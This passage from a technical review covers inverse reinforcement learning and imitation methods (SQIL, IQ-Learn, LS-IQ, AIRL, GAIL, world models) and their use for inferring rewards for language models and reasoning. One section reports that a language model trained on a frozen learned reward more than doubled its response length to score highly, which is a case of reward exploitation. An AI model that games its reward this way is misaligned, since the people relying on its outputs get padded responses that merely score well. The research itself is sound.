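*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had already used a simpler method that does not fit a reward. It assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the learner takes, then runs ordinary soft Q-learning on batches with equal numbers of each. States from which the learner can return to demonstrated behaviour acquire positive values, so it has a reason to go back after a mistake.

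The connection to cloning takes one line of algebra. Take the cloning loss for one demonstrated step, add λ times the squared implied reward, and leave out discounting:

−( Q − V(s) ) + λ ( Q − V(s′) )² = λ ( Q − V(s′) − 1/(2λ) )² + V(s) − V(s′) − 1/(4λ)

The squared term on the right is the soft Q-learning error for a step with reward 1/(2λ), which is 1 if λ is 1/2. The differences V(s) − V(s′) add up to V(s₀) if the demonstration ends in a state of value zero. SQIL drops V(s₀) and adds the squared error on the learner's steps. What Reddy and colleagues call regularised behavioural cloning keeps V(s₀) and applies the penalty to both demonstration and learner steps.

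They tested which parts matter in a lunar landing game, by starting the lander in a position that no demonstration contained. These are the best success rates over 100 consecutive episodes:

| Method | Usual start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | 93% | 67% |
| Regularised behavioural cloning | 89% | 66% |
| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| SQIL without the learner's own steps | 87% | 12% |
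| SQIL with a discount of zero | 84% | 41% |

The experiment supports the argument about cloning, because without the learner's own steps, SQIL does hardly better than a clone from the new start. SQIL beat regularised cloning by a surprisingly clear margin. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the V(s₀) term hurts performance, but the derivation doesn't show why.

When a SQIL learner imitates well, its steps get a reward of 0 even though identical demonstrated steps get 1. If each batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated and learner steps, the average reward for these steps is still at least 1/2, and Reddy and colleagues stop training when the squared error reaches its minimum. Garg and colleagues object that SQIL has no fixed point to converge to and can become numerically unstable near the end of training. They also found it uncompetitive offline and on simulated robots with a single demonstration.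 Reddy and colleagues did not prove that the learner's visitation frequencies approach the demonstrator's, and they left recovering a reward to future work.

### Arbitrary values outside the data

The cloning loss depends only on Q − V at demonstrated states. Adding 1,000 to every Q-value at a junction leaves the loss unchanged, but the reward computed from the Q-values rises by 1,000 for roads out of that junction and falls by 1,000γ for roads leading to it. Reddy and colleagues point out that in states without data, even the differences between actions' Q-values can be arbitrary.

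A penalty on the implied reward rules out the extra 1,000 wherever the training data cover both steps. Elsewhere, the Q-function depends on how the network extrapolates, so a reward computed from a good policy's Q-function can still be meaningless in states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner has visited.

### One sampled next state

The squared penalty contains an expectation over next states, but a recorded transition has only one. Using that one inside the square adds a variance:

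E[ ( Q − γV(s′) )² ] = ( Q − γE[V(s′)] )² + γ² Var[ V(s′) ]

Suppose a shortcut leads with equal probability to a dry road with value 0 or a flooded road with value −4, and there is no discounting. If Q for the shortcut is −2, the implied reward and its square are both zero. But squaring the reward computed from a single sampled next state gives (−2)² or 2², which is 4 either way. More data won't reduce this error. Training can reduce it only by moving the estimated values of the two roads closer together, which distorts the reward. SQIL's squared error has the same problem in environments with random transitions.

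*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) corrects for this with a second function, ζ(s, a), that predicts the soft value of the next state. The mean squared error of its predictions estimates the variance, and the algorithm subtracts γ² times that error. In the shortcut example, ζ is −2, its mean squared error is 4, and the corrected square is zero. The second function is unnecessary when the dynamics are deterministic.

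Their loss combines the cloning loss for all recorded actions with the corrected squared error for one *anchor action* in each state, whose reward the analyst already knows. Economists often use doing nothing as the anchor. The cloning loss determines the differences between Q-values within a state, and the anchor determines their level. The reward is then Q − γζ.

The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. Kang and colleagues prove that it reaches the global solution, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. The proof requires a network that can adjust its output at each data point independently, which very wide networks can do. The researchers tested the algorithm on simulations of John Rust's bus-engine problem, in which a manager decides when to replace engines, and on a version with a very large state space, and it matched or outperformed existing methods.

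Kang and colleagues also criticise IQ-Learn because its Q-function may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make it invalid to compute a reward from that Q-function. However, every Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward that the correspondence assigns to it. The criticism does hold in a narrower sense, because this reward may differ from the demonstrator's and IQ-Learn has no anchor to make the two match.

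### Unstable bootstrapping

Soft Q-learning fits Q to targets that contain its own estimate of the next state's value. This is *bootstrapping*, and it can make errors grow. Suppose a road leads to a car park where the driver stays forever, and no step has any reward, so both true values are zero. A very simple model gives the road a value of w and the car park a value of 2w. With a discount of 0.99, both targets are 0.99 × 2w. The least-squares fit to them is

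new w = ( 1 × 1.98w + 2 × 1.98w ) / (1² + 2²) = 1.188w

Any starting error grows by 19 per cent each round, so after 50 rounds it is more than 5,000 times as large. This happens even though the model can represent the right answer exactly and the data are perfect. Kang and colleagues cite this kind of divergence as a reason to minimise an explicit error by gradient descent instead of repeatedly refitting.

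A common remedy is to compute targets from an older, slowly changing copy of the network. Garg and colleagues found this helpful for continuous control. *LS-IQ* (2023), a least-squares variant, also changes the penalty, applying it to a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's steps. With equal shares, the best reward for a given policy is

r(s, a) = ( d_D − d_π ) / ( c ( d_D + d_π ) )

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With the penalty on demonstrated steps only, the reward has no lower limit where the demonstrator seldom goes. Bounded rewards imply bounded returns, so a program can safely clip its targets.

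LS-IQ goes further, using a fixed Q-value target for demonstrated steps and a fixed reward target for the learner's steps. It outperformed strong baselines, particularly when the demonstrations contained no actions and a separate model had to predict them. The paper calls the fixed Q-value target a heuristic that is fundamental to stable learning, but it does not establish why or measure the resulting bias.

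### A reward tied to the training dynamics

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in a changed environment. The earlier example of two villages shows how this happens. Road A leads to village X and road B to village Y, road B's reward is 1 lower than road A's, and drivers take road A 73 per cent of the time. A very weak penalty selects the reward with the smallest average square, which spreads the difference of 1 over both steps of the trip.

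| | True reward | Smallest reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Road A | 0 | 0.13 |
| Leaving village X | 0 | 0.13 |
| Road B | −1 | −0.37 |
| Leaving village Y | 0 | −0.37 |
| Share taking road A, original map | 73% | 73% |
| Share taking road A after a diversion to village Y | 73% | 62% |

Half of road A's advantage has moved to the road after village X, so drivers diverted to village Y lose that half. Better optimisation or more trips wouldn't help, because the method should return the right-hand column on this map.

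### Cloning first and solving for the reward afterwards

If the likelihood is only a cloning loss, a program can just as well clone the policy first and then infer the reward separately. Treating IRL as classification is older than deep learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL, in which a classifier predicts the demonstrator's action using Q-values as its scores. Those Q-values are linear in the demonstrator's feature expectations, so the classifier's weights are also the reward weights.

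*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes no such assumption about the reward. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and states its average reward g(s) in every state. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks the same action. After cloning, the program solves an equation that is linear in Q:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from μ

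r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s)

This Q evaluates the reference policy and is not the demonstrator's soft Q-function. It contains no log-sum-exp, and standard regression methods can estimate it from recorded transitions. These methods still bootstrap, so the method's error bound requires data that cover the reference policy's behaviour well.

For the two villages, we can take the anchors to be road A and the only road out of each village, all with a reward of zero. The formula then gives road B a reward of ln 0.27 − ln 0.73 = −1, and the resulting prediction is correct: 73 per cent of drivers take road A after the diversion. If drivers instead prefer road A because of the scenery after village X, the formula gives the same reward, but the prediction is wrong because only half of them would take road A after the diversion.

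Starting from log-probabilities magnifies small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. If an action's true probability is 0.2 per cent and the clone estimates 0.1 per cent, the log-probability is off by 0.69, even though the error hardly matters for imitation. The paper's error bound therefore grows when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic.

The experiments compared estimated rewards with the true ones in simulations with an anchor action. The baseline was DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its values from anchor transitions alone. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, the new method's mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for the new method and 0.70 for DeepPQR. In a separate test with 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed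 below 0.5.

The anchor can be replaced with a second dataset that records how well things turned out in each state but not which actions were taken. A hospital might have such data for standard care. The average outcome in each state gives g(s), with the demonstrator's own policy as the reference. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 of these outcome trajectories, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 using an anchor.

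Coherent soft imitation learning, introduced by Joe Watson and co-workers in 2023, also begins with a clone but aims for better behaviour. Its reward is the clone's log-probabilities relative to those of a reference policy. The clone is already soft-optimal for this reward, so reinforcement learning can start from it and improve its behaviour where there are few demonstrations.

### Testing the reward itself

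IQ-Learn was a large advance in imitation in 2021. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the demonstrator. Garg and colleagues also measured how well its rewards correlated with the true ones. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. On the video game Pong, IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.67.

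The Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, which is a lenient test. Potential shaping largely cancels when rewards are summed, so a heavily shaped reward can still score well. Hopper's episodes also end when the robot falls, so a reward that did little more than count steps would correlate with the true total.

Chen and colleagues later made a stricter comparison, using individual states and actions. Across six tasks with mazes, a simulated kitchen and robot manipulation, the average correlation was 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.66 for AIRL. Q-score matching, the Chen team's own loop-free method, averaged 0.77 and ranked highest on five of the six tasks.

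Q-score matching fits its Q-function to the slopes of a cloned diffusion policy, with an extra loss that keeps each demonstrated action's value above those of slightly altered actions. A second network then learns V. For a temperature of 1 it minimises the average of

exp(z) − z − 1, where z = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over actions from a reference policy. Setting the derivative to zero makes the average of exp(Q − V) equal to one, so V is the logarithm of the average exponentiated Q-value. The network thus learns the soft value without computing an integral over actions.

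The slopes do not determine the constants, so the method chooses them mainly by keeping the squared implied reward small along recorded transitions. It also sets the value of final states to zero. Omitting the constants worsened the results in every kind of task. Using fewer demonstrations did too, because it left fewer actions from which to learn the Q-function.

Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished rewards in the mazes and the kitchen, and in most settings these policies performed as well as or better than the alternatives. However, the new policies acted under the same dynamics as the demonstrator, and choosing the constants to keep rewards small is nearly the same as the rule that spread road A's advantage over two steps. Success in these tests therefore doesn't imply that the rewards would still work after a diversion.

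## What happens when states are images or text

In 2018 Tucker and colleagues tried adversarial IRL (AIRL) on video games whose states are screen images. For each game they trained a policy on the true score and recorded eight of its trajectories as demonstrations. Their baseline was AIRL with convolutional networks for the policy and the reward. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, this baseline scored zero points, no better than random play, while the demonstrator scored over 400.

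Giving the discriminator more data helped. In the baseline, it compared the demonstrations with only the latest 1,024 frames of the policy's play, so the researchers added frames from earlier rounds of training. They also rescaled the reward after every update to keep its mean and spread constant, and they tried compressing each frame into a short list of numbers for the reward network. With the larger dataset, the policy scored some points on Enduro, with or without compression. It learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored far below the demonstrator. On Catcher, a much simpler game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions nearly matched the demonstrator.

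All these scores are for the policy trained alongside the reward. Tucker and colleagues did not train a new policy on the finished reward, so the Catcher result is evidence that the policy imitated well, but not that the reward can be reused.

### Why classifiers fail on images

A discriminator trained on only a few demonstrations can memorise their images. Suppose it outputs D = 0.01 for every frame of the policy's driving, because none matches a memorised frame. The log-odds reward is then −4.6 whether the car drives well or crashes, so the policy can't learn from it which driving is better.

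Tucker and colleagues tested for overfitting by showing the discriminator new trajectories from the same demonstrator, and counted it as overfitted if it attributed more than half of them to the learner. Larger datasets sharply reduced overfitting. On Enduro, compression reduced it even more. A discriminator trained on 1,024 compressed frames overfitted less than one trained on about 16,000 raw frames. But dataset size affected the policy's score more than compression did, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

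Game rewards also tend to depend on a few pixels. For example, a shot that misses its target by one pixel does not score. Such rewards are harder to learn when some demonstrations dodge an obstacle on one side and some on the other, because a reward network whose output varies too smoothly may give both moves similar rewards in the same position.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found that discriminators also exploit visual details unrelated to the task. The researchers recorded 100 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm lifting a red block, and trained GAIL on camera images. GAIL could learn the task when the red block was alone on the table, but it failed when they added two more blocks, because the discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. An improved version of GAIL did much better when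 the researchers started training episodes from those same positions.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can recognise demonstrations because the block rises. Once the robot lifts the block as often as the demonstrator does, only the irrelevant details distinguish its attempts from the demonstrations, so further training makes the discriminator rely more on those details. The robot doesn't control where the spare blocks start or how bright the room is, so no policy can remove these differences.

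Żołna and colleagues fixed this by using the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has done almost nothing. Any visible difference between demonstrations and robot episodes in these frames should be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, the algorithm trains it to stop telling the two apart. On the task with spare blocks, the best score in the first 12 hours of training was about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for GAIL with the same other improvements. Both versions also trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images. Without these alterations, the scores fell to about 10 and 5 respectively.

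The researchers also tested the ordinary and corrected discriminators on 25 demonstrations held out of training. The ordinary one classified them as the robot's, while the corrected one scored them like the training demonstrations. This tests the reward directly, though only on good behaviour, whereas the main results measured the imitating policy. The method depends on the designer finding frames that contain no information about the task, which would be difficult if the demonstrator's choice of starting position mattered.

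### What compression assumes

A common remedy is to replace each image with a much shorter description. *Encoders* are networks that compute such descriptions. A *latent world model* adds a prediction of how the description changes, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes as

z = e(o) and z′ ~ p( · | z, a )

where o is the image, z is its description and a is the action. A planner can then simulate the future without predicting any pixels.

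For reward inference, this works only if the description z contains everything in the image that affects the reward and everything the demonstrator uses to predict what happens next. The reward network has to give the same reward to any two images with the same description.

Suppose drivers can see whether a road is wet. They take a shortcut on 90 per cent of dry days and 10 per cent of wet days, and half of all days are wet. If this is a one-step choice, the shortcut's value is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the alternative's on dry days and 2.2 lower on wet days. If the encoder discards wetness, the two kinds of day become indistinguishable. Drivers take the shortcut on half of all days, so the fitted difference in value is zero. More demonstrations would make the analyst more confident in this wrong estimate.

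The way encoders are trained often makes them lose small objects. Tucker and colleagues used an autoencoder, which learns a description from which a second network can redraw the image. Suppose a white ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in a black frame. Leaving it out adds about 0.0006 to the mean squared error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.024 in the brightness of every pixel adds the same amount. The training objective therefore penalizes a missing ball and a slightly grey background equally, although only the ball matters for the score.

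Tucker and colleagues found that the ball almost vanished from some reconstructed frames of Pong. They addressed this with a network that assigns each pixel to one of a few learned colour classes, since simple games use few colours. The network drew the ball much more sharply, with about the same mean squared error as before. However, they trained the encoder on frames from random play, which they noted seldom reaches many of the important states.

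An encoder that keeps every detail can also cause problems. In *SeMAIL* (2023), a demonstrator and a learner controlled the same simulated cheetah in front of different background videos. When the world model kept the whole image, the discriminator used the background to identify the learner, and the probability it assigned to the learner being the demonstrator was near zero. Separating the cheetah's body from the background raised this probability to nearly 0.5, and the learner imitated better. The designer of an encoder therefore has to decide which details matter before knowing the reward, and that choice limits which rewards the method can find.

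### Learning from camera images since 2019

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, cited the failure on Atari games and changed the data instead of the encoder. Their method, T-REX, requires a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best. It fits a reward to pairs of trajectories using

P( trajectory j is better than i ) = exp R(j) / ( exp R(i) + exp R(j) )

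This has the same form as the MaxEnt model, but the partition function contains only two trajectories, so the program can compute it exactly. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain a ranking, and the poor trajectories provide data on what to avoid. After fitting the reward, the researchers trained a new policy on it, and that policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration on Atari games and simulated robots. This tested the reward, but it doesn't show that unranked demonstrations would have been enough.

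World models have since made reward learning from unranked images more practical. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) compared a reward computed from a world model's descriptions with one computed from raw observations. With the raw-observation reward, the learner performed slightly worse when observations were simple and failed completely when they had many dimensions. These results are indirect evidence about the reward because they measure the learner's performance.

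*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) extends the planning method from Han and colleagues' vehicle study, which used positions and speeds, to real robots with 64-by-64 camera images. The robot receives recordings of the task without the demonstrator's actions. It learns an encoder, a world model, a reward, a value function and a policy at the same time, from scratch. Training raises the reward on demonstrated transitions and lowers it on everything the robot has done so far, rather than fitting it by maximum likelihood. A penalty keeps the reward from changing too abruptly.

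These are average success rates over three training runs:

| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, best saved version | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| New method, final version | 62% | 68% | 35% |
| Same method without the planner, best version | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Behavioural cloning, with recorded actions | 94% | 12% | 34% |

Learning to pick and place took under 40 minutes. AIRL had almost no success in simulation, even with some of the same improvements, so the researchers didn't try it on the real robots. The gap between the best and final versions matters in practice because the researchers chose the best version afterwards, using success labels that a user might not have.

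The encoder is trained only to predict its own future descriptions. When the researchers also trained it on the reward and value losses, the descriptions collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward could no longer distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour. However, training on prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the information the reward depends on. The researchers say that which task details such an encoder should keep is still an open question.

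The planner uses the learned reward whenever the robot moves, so these success rates depend on the reward more than an ordinary policy's would. But nobody froze the reward and trained a new learner on it. In one experiment, the robot reused its networks on a new task, such as pushing the block the other way, and learned faster than from scratch. It kept training the reward on the new task, so this mostly shows that the learned descriptions are reusable. In a more direct test, on held-out recordings of block pushing, the world model was only modestly good at predicting the learned reward and responding to the robot's actions.

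Pretrained visual encoders offer another way to reduce the data a robot needs. Han and colleagues note that several earlier real-robot methods relied on pretrained visual features or existing models of the task. They leave open whether large pretrained models can be combined with a learner like theirs. Value-based methods such as IQ-Learn avoid the discriminator. On Pong, IQ-Learn's recovered rewards correlated with the true rewards, which is a direct test of the learned reward, but a new policy trained on that reward could still exploit its errors.

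### Text as a decision process

Language models generate text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. Trajectory entropy therefore equals causal entropy, and MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL are the same method.

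Exact computation is still impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. On a road map, many routes pass through the same junction, so a program can compute the junction's soft value once and reuse it for all of them. Different texts never share a state in this way, because the state contains everything written so far.

This also limits what can be learned from demonstrations. Without discounting, unlimited data determine the total reward of every complete text up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. Suppose a model writes "12 − 8 = 5". One reward function subtracts 3 for the token "5", and another subtracts 3 for whichever token comes next. Every complete text has the same total under both, so they imply the same policy. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help, because AIRL's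 decomposability condition fails when the only linked texts are those that differ just in their last token. The ambiguity doesn't affect text generation, but it matters if someone wants to use the reward to find the step where an argument goes wrong.

### Fine-tuning language models with IQ-Learn

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example texts by maximising the likelihood of each next token, which is behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds IQ-Learn's penalty on the squared implied reward to this loss, with weight λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The program computes V from the scores the language model already produces for each token, so it needs no second network. The text so far and the chosen token completely determine the next state, so the single recorded next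 state is enough to compute the penalty exactly.

The experiments compared IQ-Learn with ordinary fine-tuning and with GAIL on summarising, translation and school mathematics problems. The models had between 250 million and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. IQ-Learn gave small improvements in quality, most clearly in mathematics, and noticeably more varied outputs. GAIL needed a model that had already been fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and it was very hard to stabilise on one family of models.

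IQ-Learn also had an advantage in training time. One update took 4 per cent longer than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest of three models that Wulfmeier and colleagues timed, and 31 per cent longer on the largest. Generating new text for the learner to train on would have more than doubled these times. Training on such text made the outputs more varied but hardly improved their quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a language model can't take back a token, so it has no way to return to demonstrated text after a mistake. In the robot and game experiments, practising that return was one of the main benefits of interaction.

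They tested the implied rewards by correlating them with standard quality scores on texts the models had generated. The test used a version of IQ-Learn in which a tenth of the training data came from the model itself. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one set of summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. The mathematics score depends only on the final answer, which is a small part of the text. Rewards computed from models fine-tuned by ordinary behavioural cloning had correlations close to zero, but this is a weak baseline because cloning leaves the level of V arbitrary. They did not train a new model on the rewards.

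### Recovering a known training goal

Language models can also be the demonstrators. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then tried to recover that reward from text. They used a form of maximum margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text. This method doesn't model the demonstrator as soft-optimal.

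The best recovered rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. The researchers then used the rewards to train language models again:

| Share of outputs that were toxic | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against toxicity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Training on the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
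| Training on a good recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Training on a poor recovered reward | 16.5% | 23.6% |

This is a stronger test than a correlation, and the good rewards passed it. The poor rewards came from models whose original training had gone badly, and they made the smaller model more toxic than before. Eight of the 60 rewards saved during one fit had similarly high classification scores but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic text or rewarded other text.

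The experiment was easier than auditing an unfamiliar model, because the researchers chose toxic and non-toxic examples knowing that toxicity was the goal. A classifier trained on such examples would learn to recognise toxicity even if the language model had been optimising for something else.

### Rewards for reasoning

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which requires a way to check them. Many questions have good worked solutions but no automatic check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token from expert solutions. The paper argues that an explicit reward is useful because developers can combine it with other goals, such as keeping the reasoning short.

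In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted adversarial IRL to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested their rewards in more ways than most. To stop the critic from just recognising the expert's style, they counted a model's own solution as a good example if its final answer matched the expert's. The bad examples were solutions with different answers and expert solutions with errors they had inserted. The method needs no separate answer checker, but comparing answers with the expert's provides much of the same information.

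Training on the learned reward beat ordinary fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset when the best version of the reward was chosen for each. Scoring only the end of a solution usually worked best. On school mathematics, one model solved 86 per cent of problems when the critic scored only the end, 70 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 38 per cent when the critic scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failures of token-level scoring to noise from the critic's mistakes.

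They then used the finished rewards to choose the best of 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17 points, was for the model that had fallen to 38 per cent. Rewards learned with other models, and often on other datasets, also helped to choose among an ordinarily fine-tuned model's solutions in all 18 combinations. This is good evidence that the rewards hold information about solution quality, but it is a less demanding test than training a new model, because training can find text that the reward scores too highly.

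The researchers also changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the best model, this drop was within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by chance. The critic probably learned to locate errors from its training on solutions with inserted errors. Demonstrations alone could not have taught it this, because they don't determine how a reward is divided among tokens.

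*LC-ERD* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity differently. It treats a language model's token scores as soft Q-values and selects the smallest reward consistent with them, which it says effectively eliminates the ambiguity. This rule does give a unique answer, but so would many others, and the paper gives no reason to prefer the smallest reward.

### Optimising a frozen reward for text

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026) examined what happens when a model trains on a fixed reward. They described each response by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish example responses from the model's own. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's output. The 4,000 examples came from a stronger language model, which wrote separate answers for adults and children.

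They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this reward, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Another language model then compared its responses with the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning alone won 79.0 per cent of these comparisons, excluding ties.

| Features in the reward | Reward frozen | Reward refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

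With the frozen reward, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because the first fit had given length a positive weight. The examples averaged 532 tokens. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more typical of the examples than the real examples were. Refitting the reward kept responses at around 648 tokens.

The frozen reward worked well once length was removed, so a learned reward for text can remain useful when a model is trained to maximise it. But the researchers could identify the problem only because each weight belonged to a named feature. Learning the weights was also not always worthwhile. On a second model, training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9 per cent of comparisons, while training on the learned reward won 61.8 per cent.

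*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) expresses the whole reward as readable computer code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search keeps and improves those that best explain the demonstrations. The researchers trained policies on these rewards for simulated robots, instruction-following in a grid world and tasks on an Android phone. The policies performed strongly compared with imitation learning and with reinforcement learning on the true reward.
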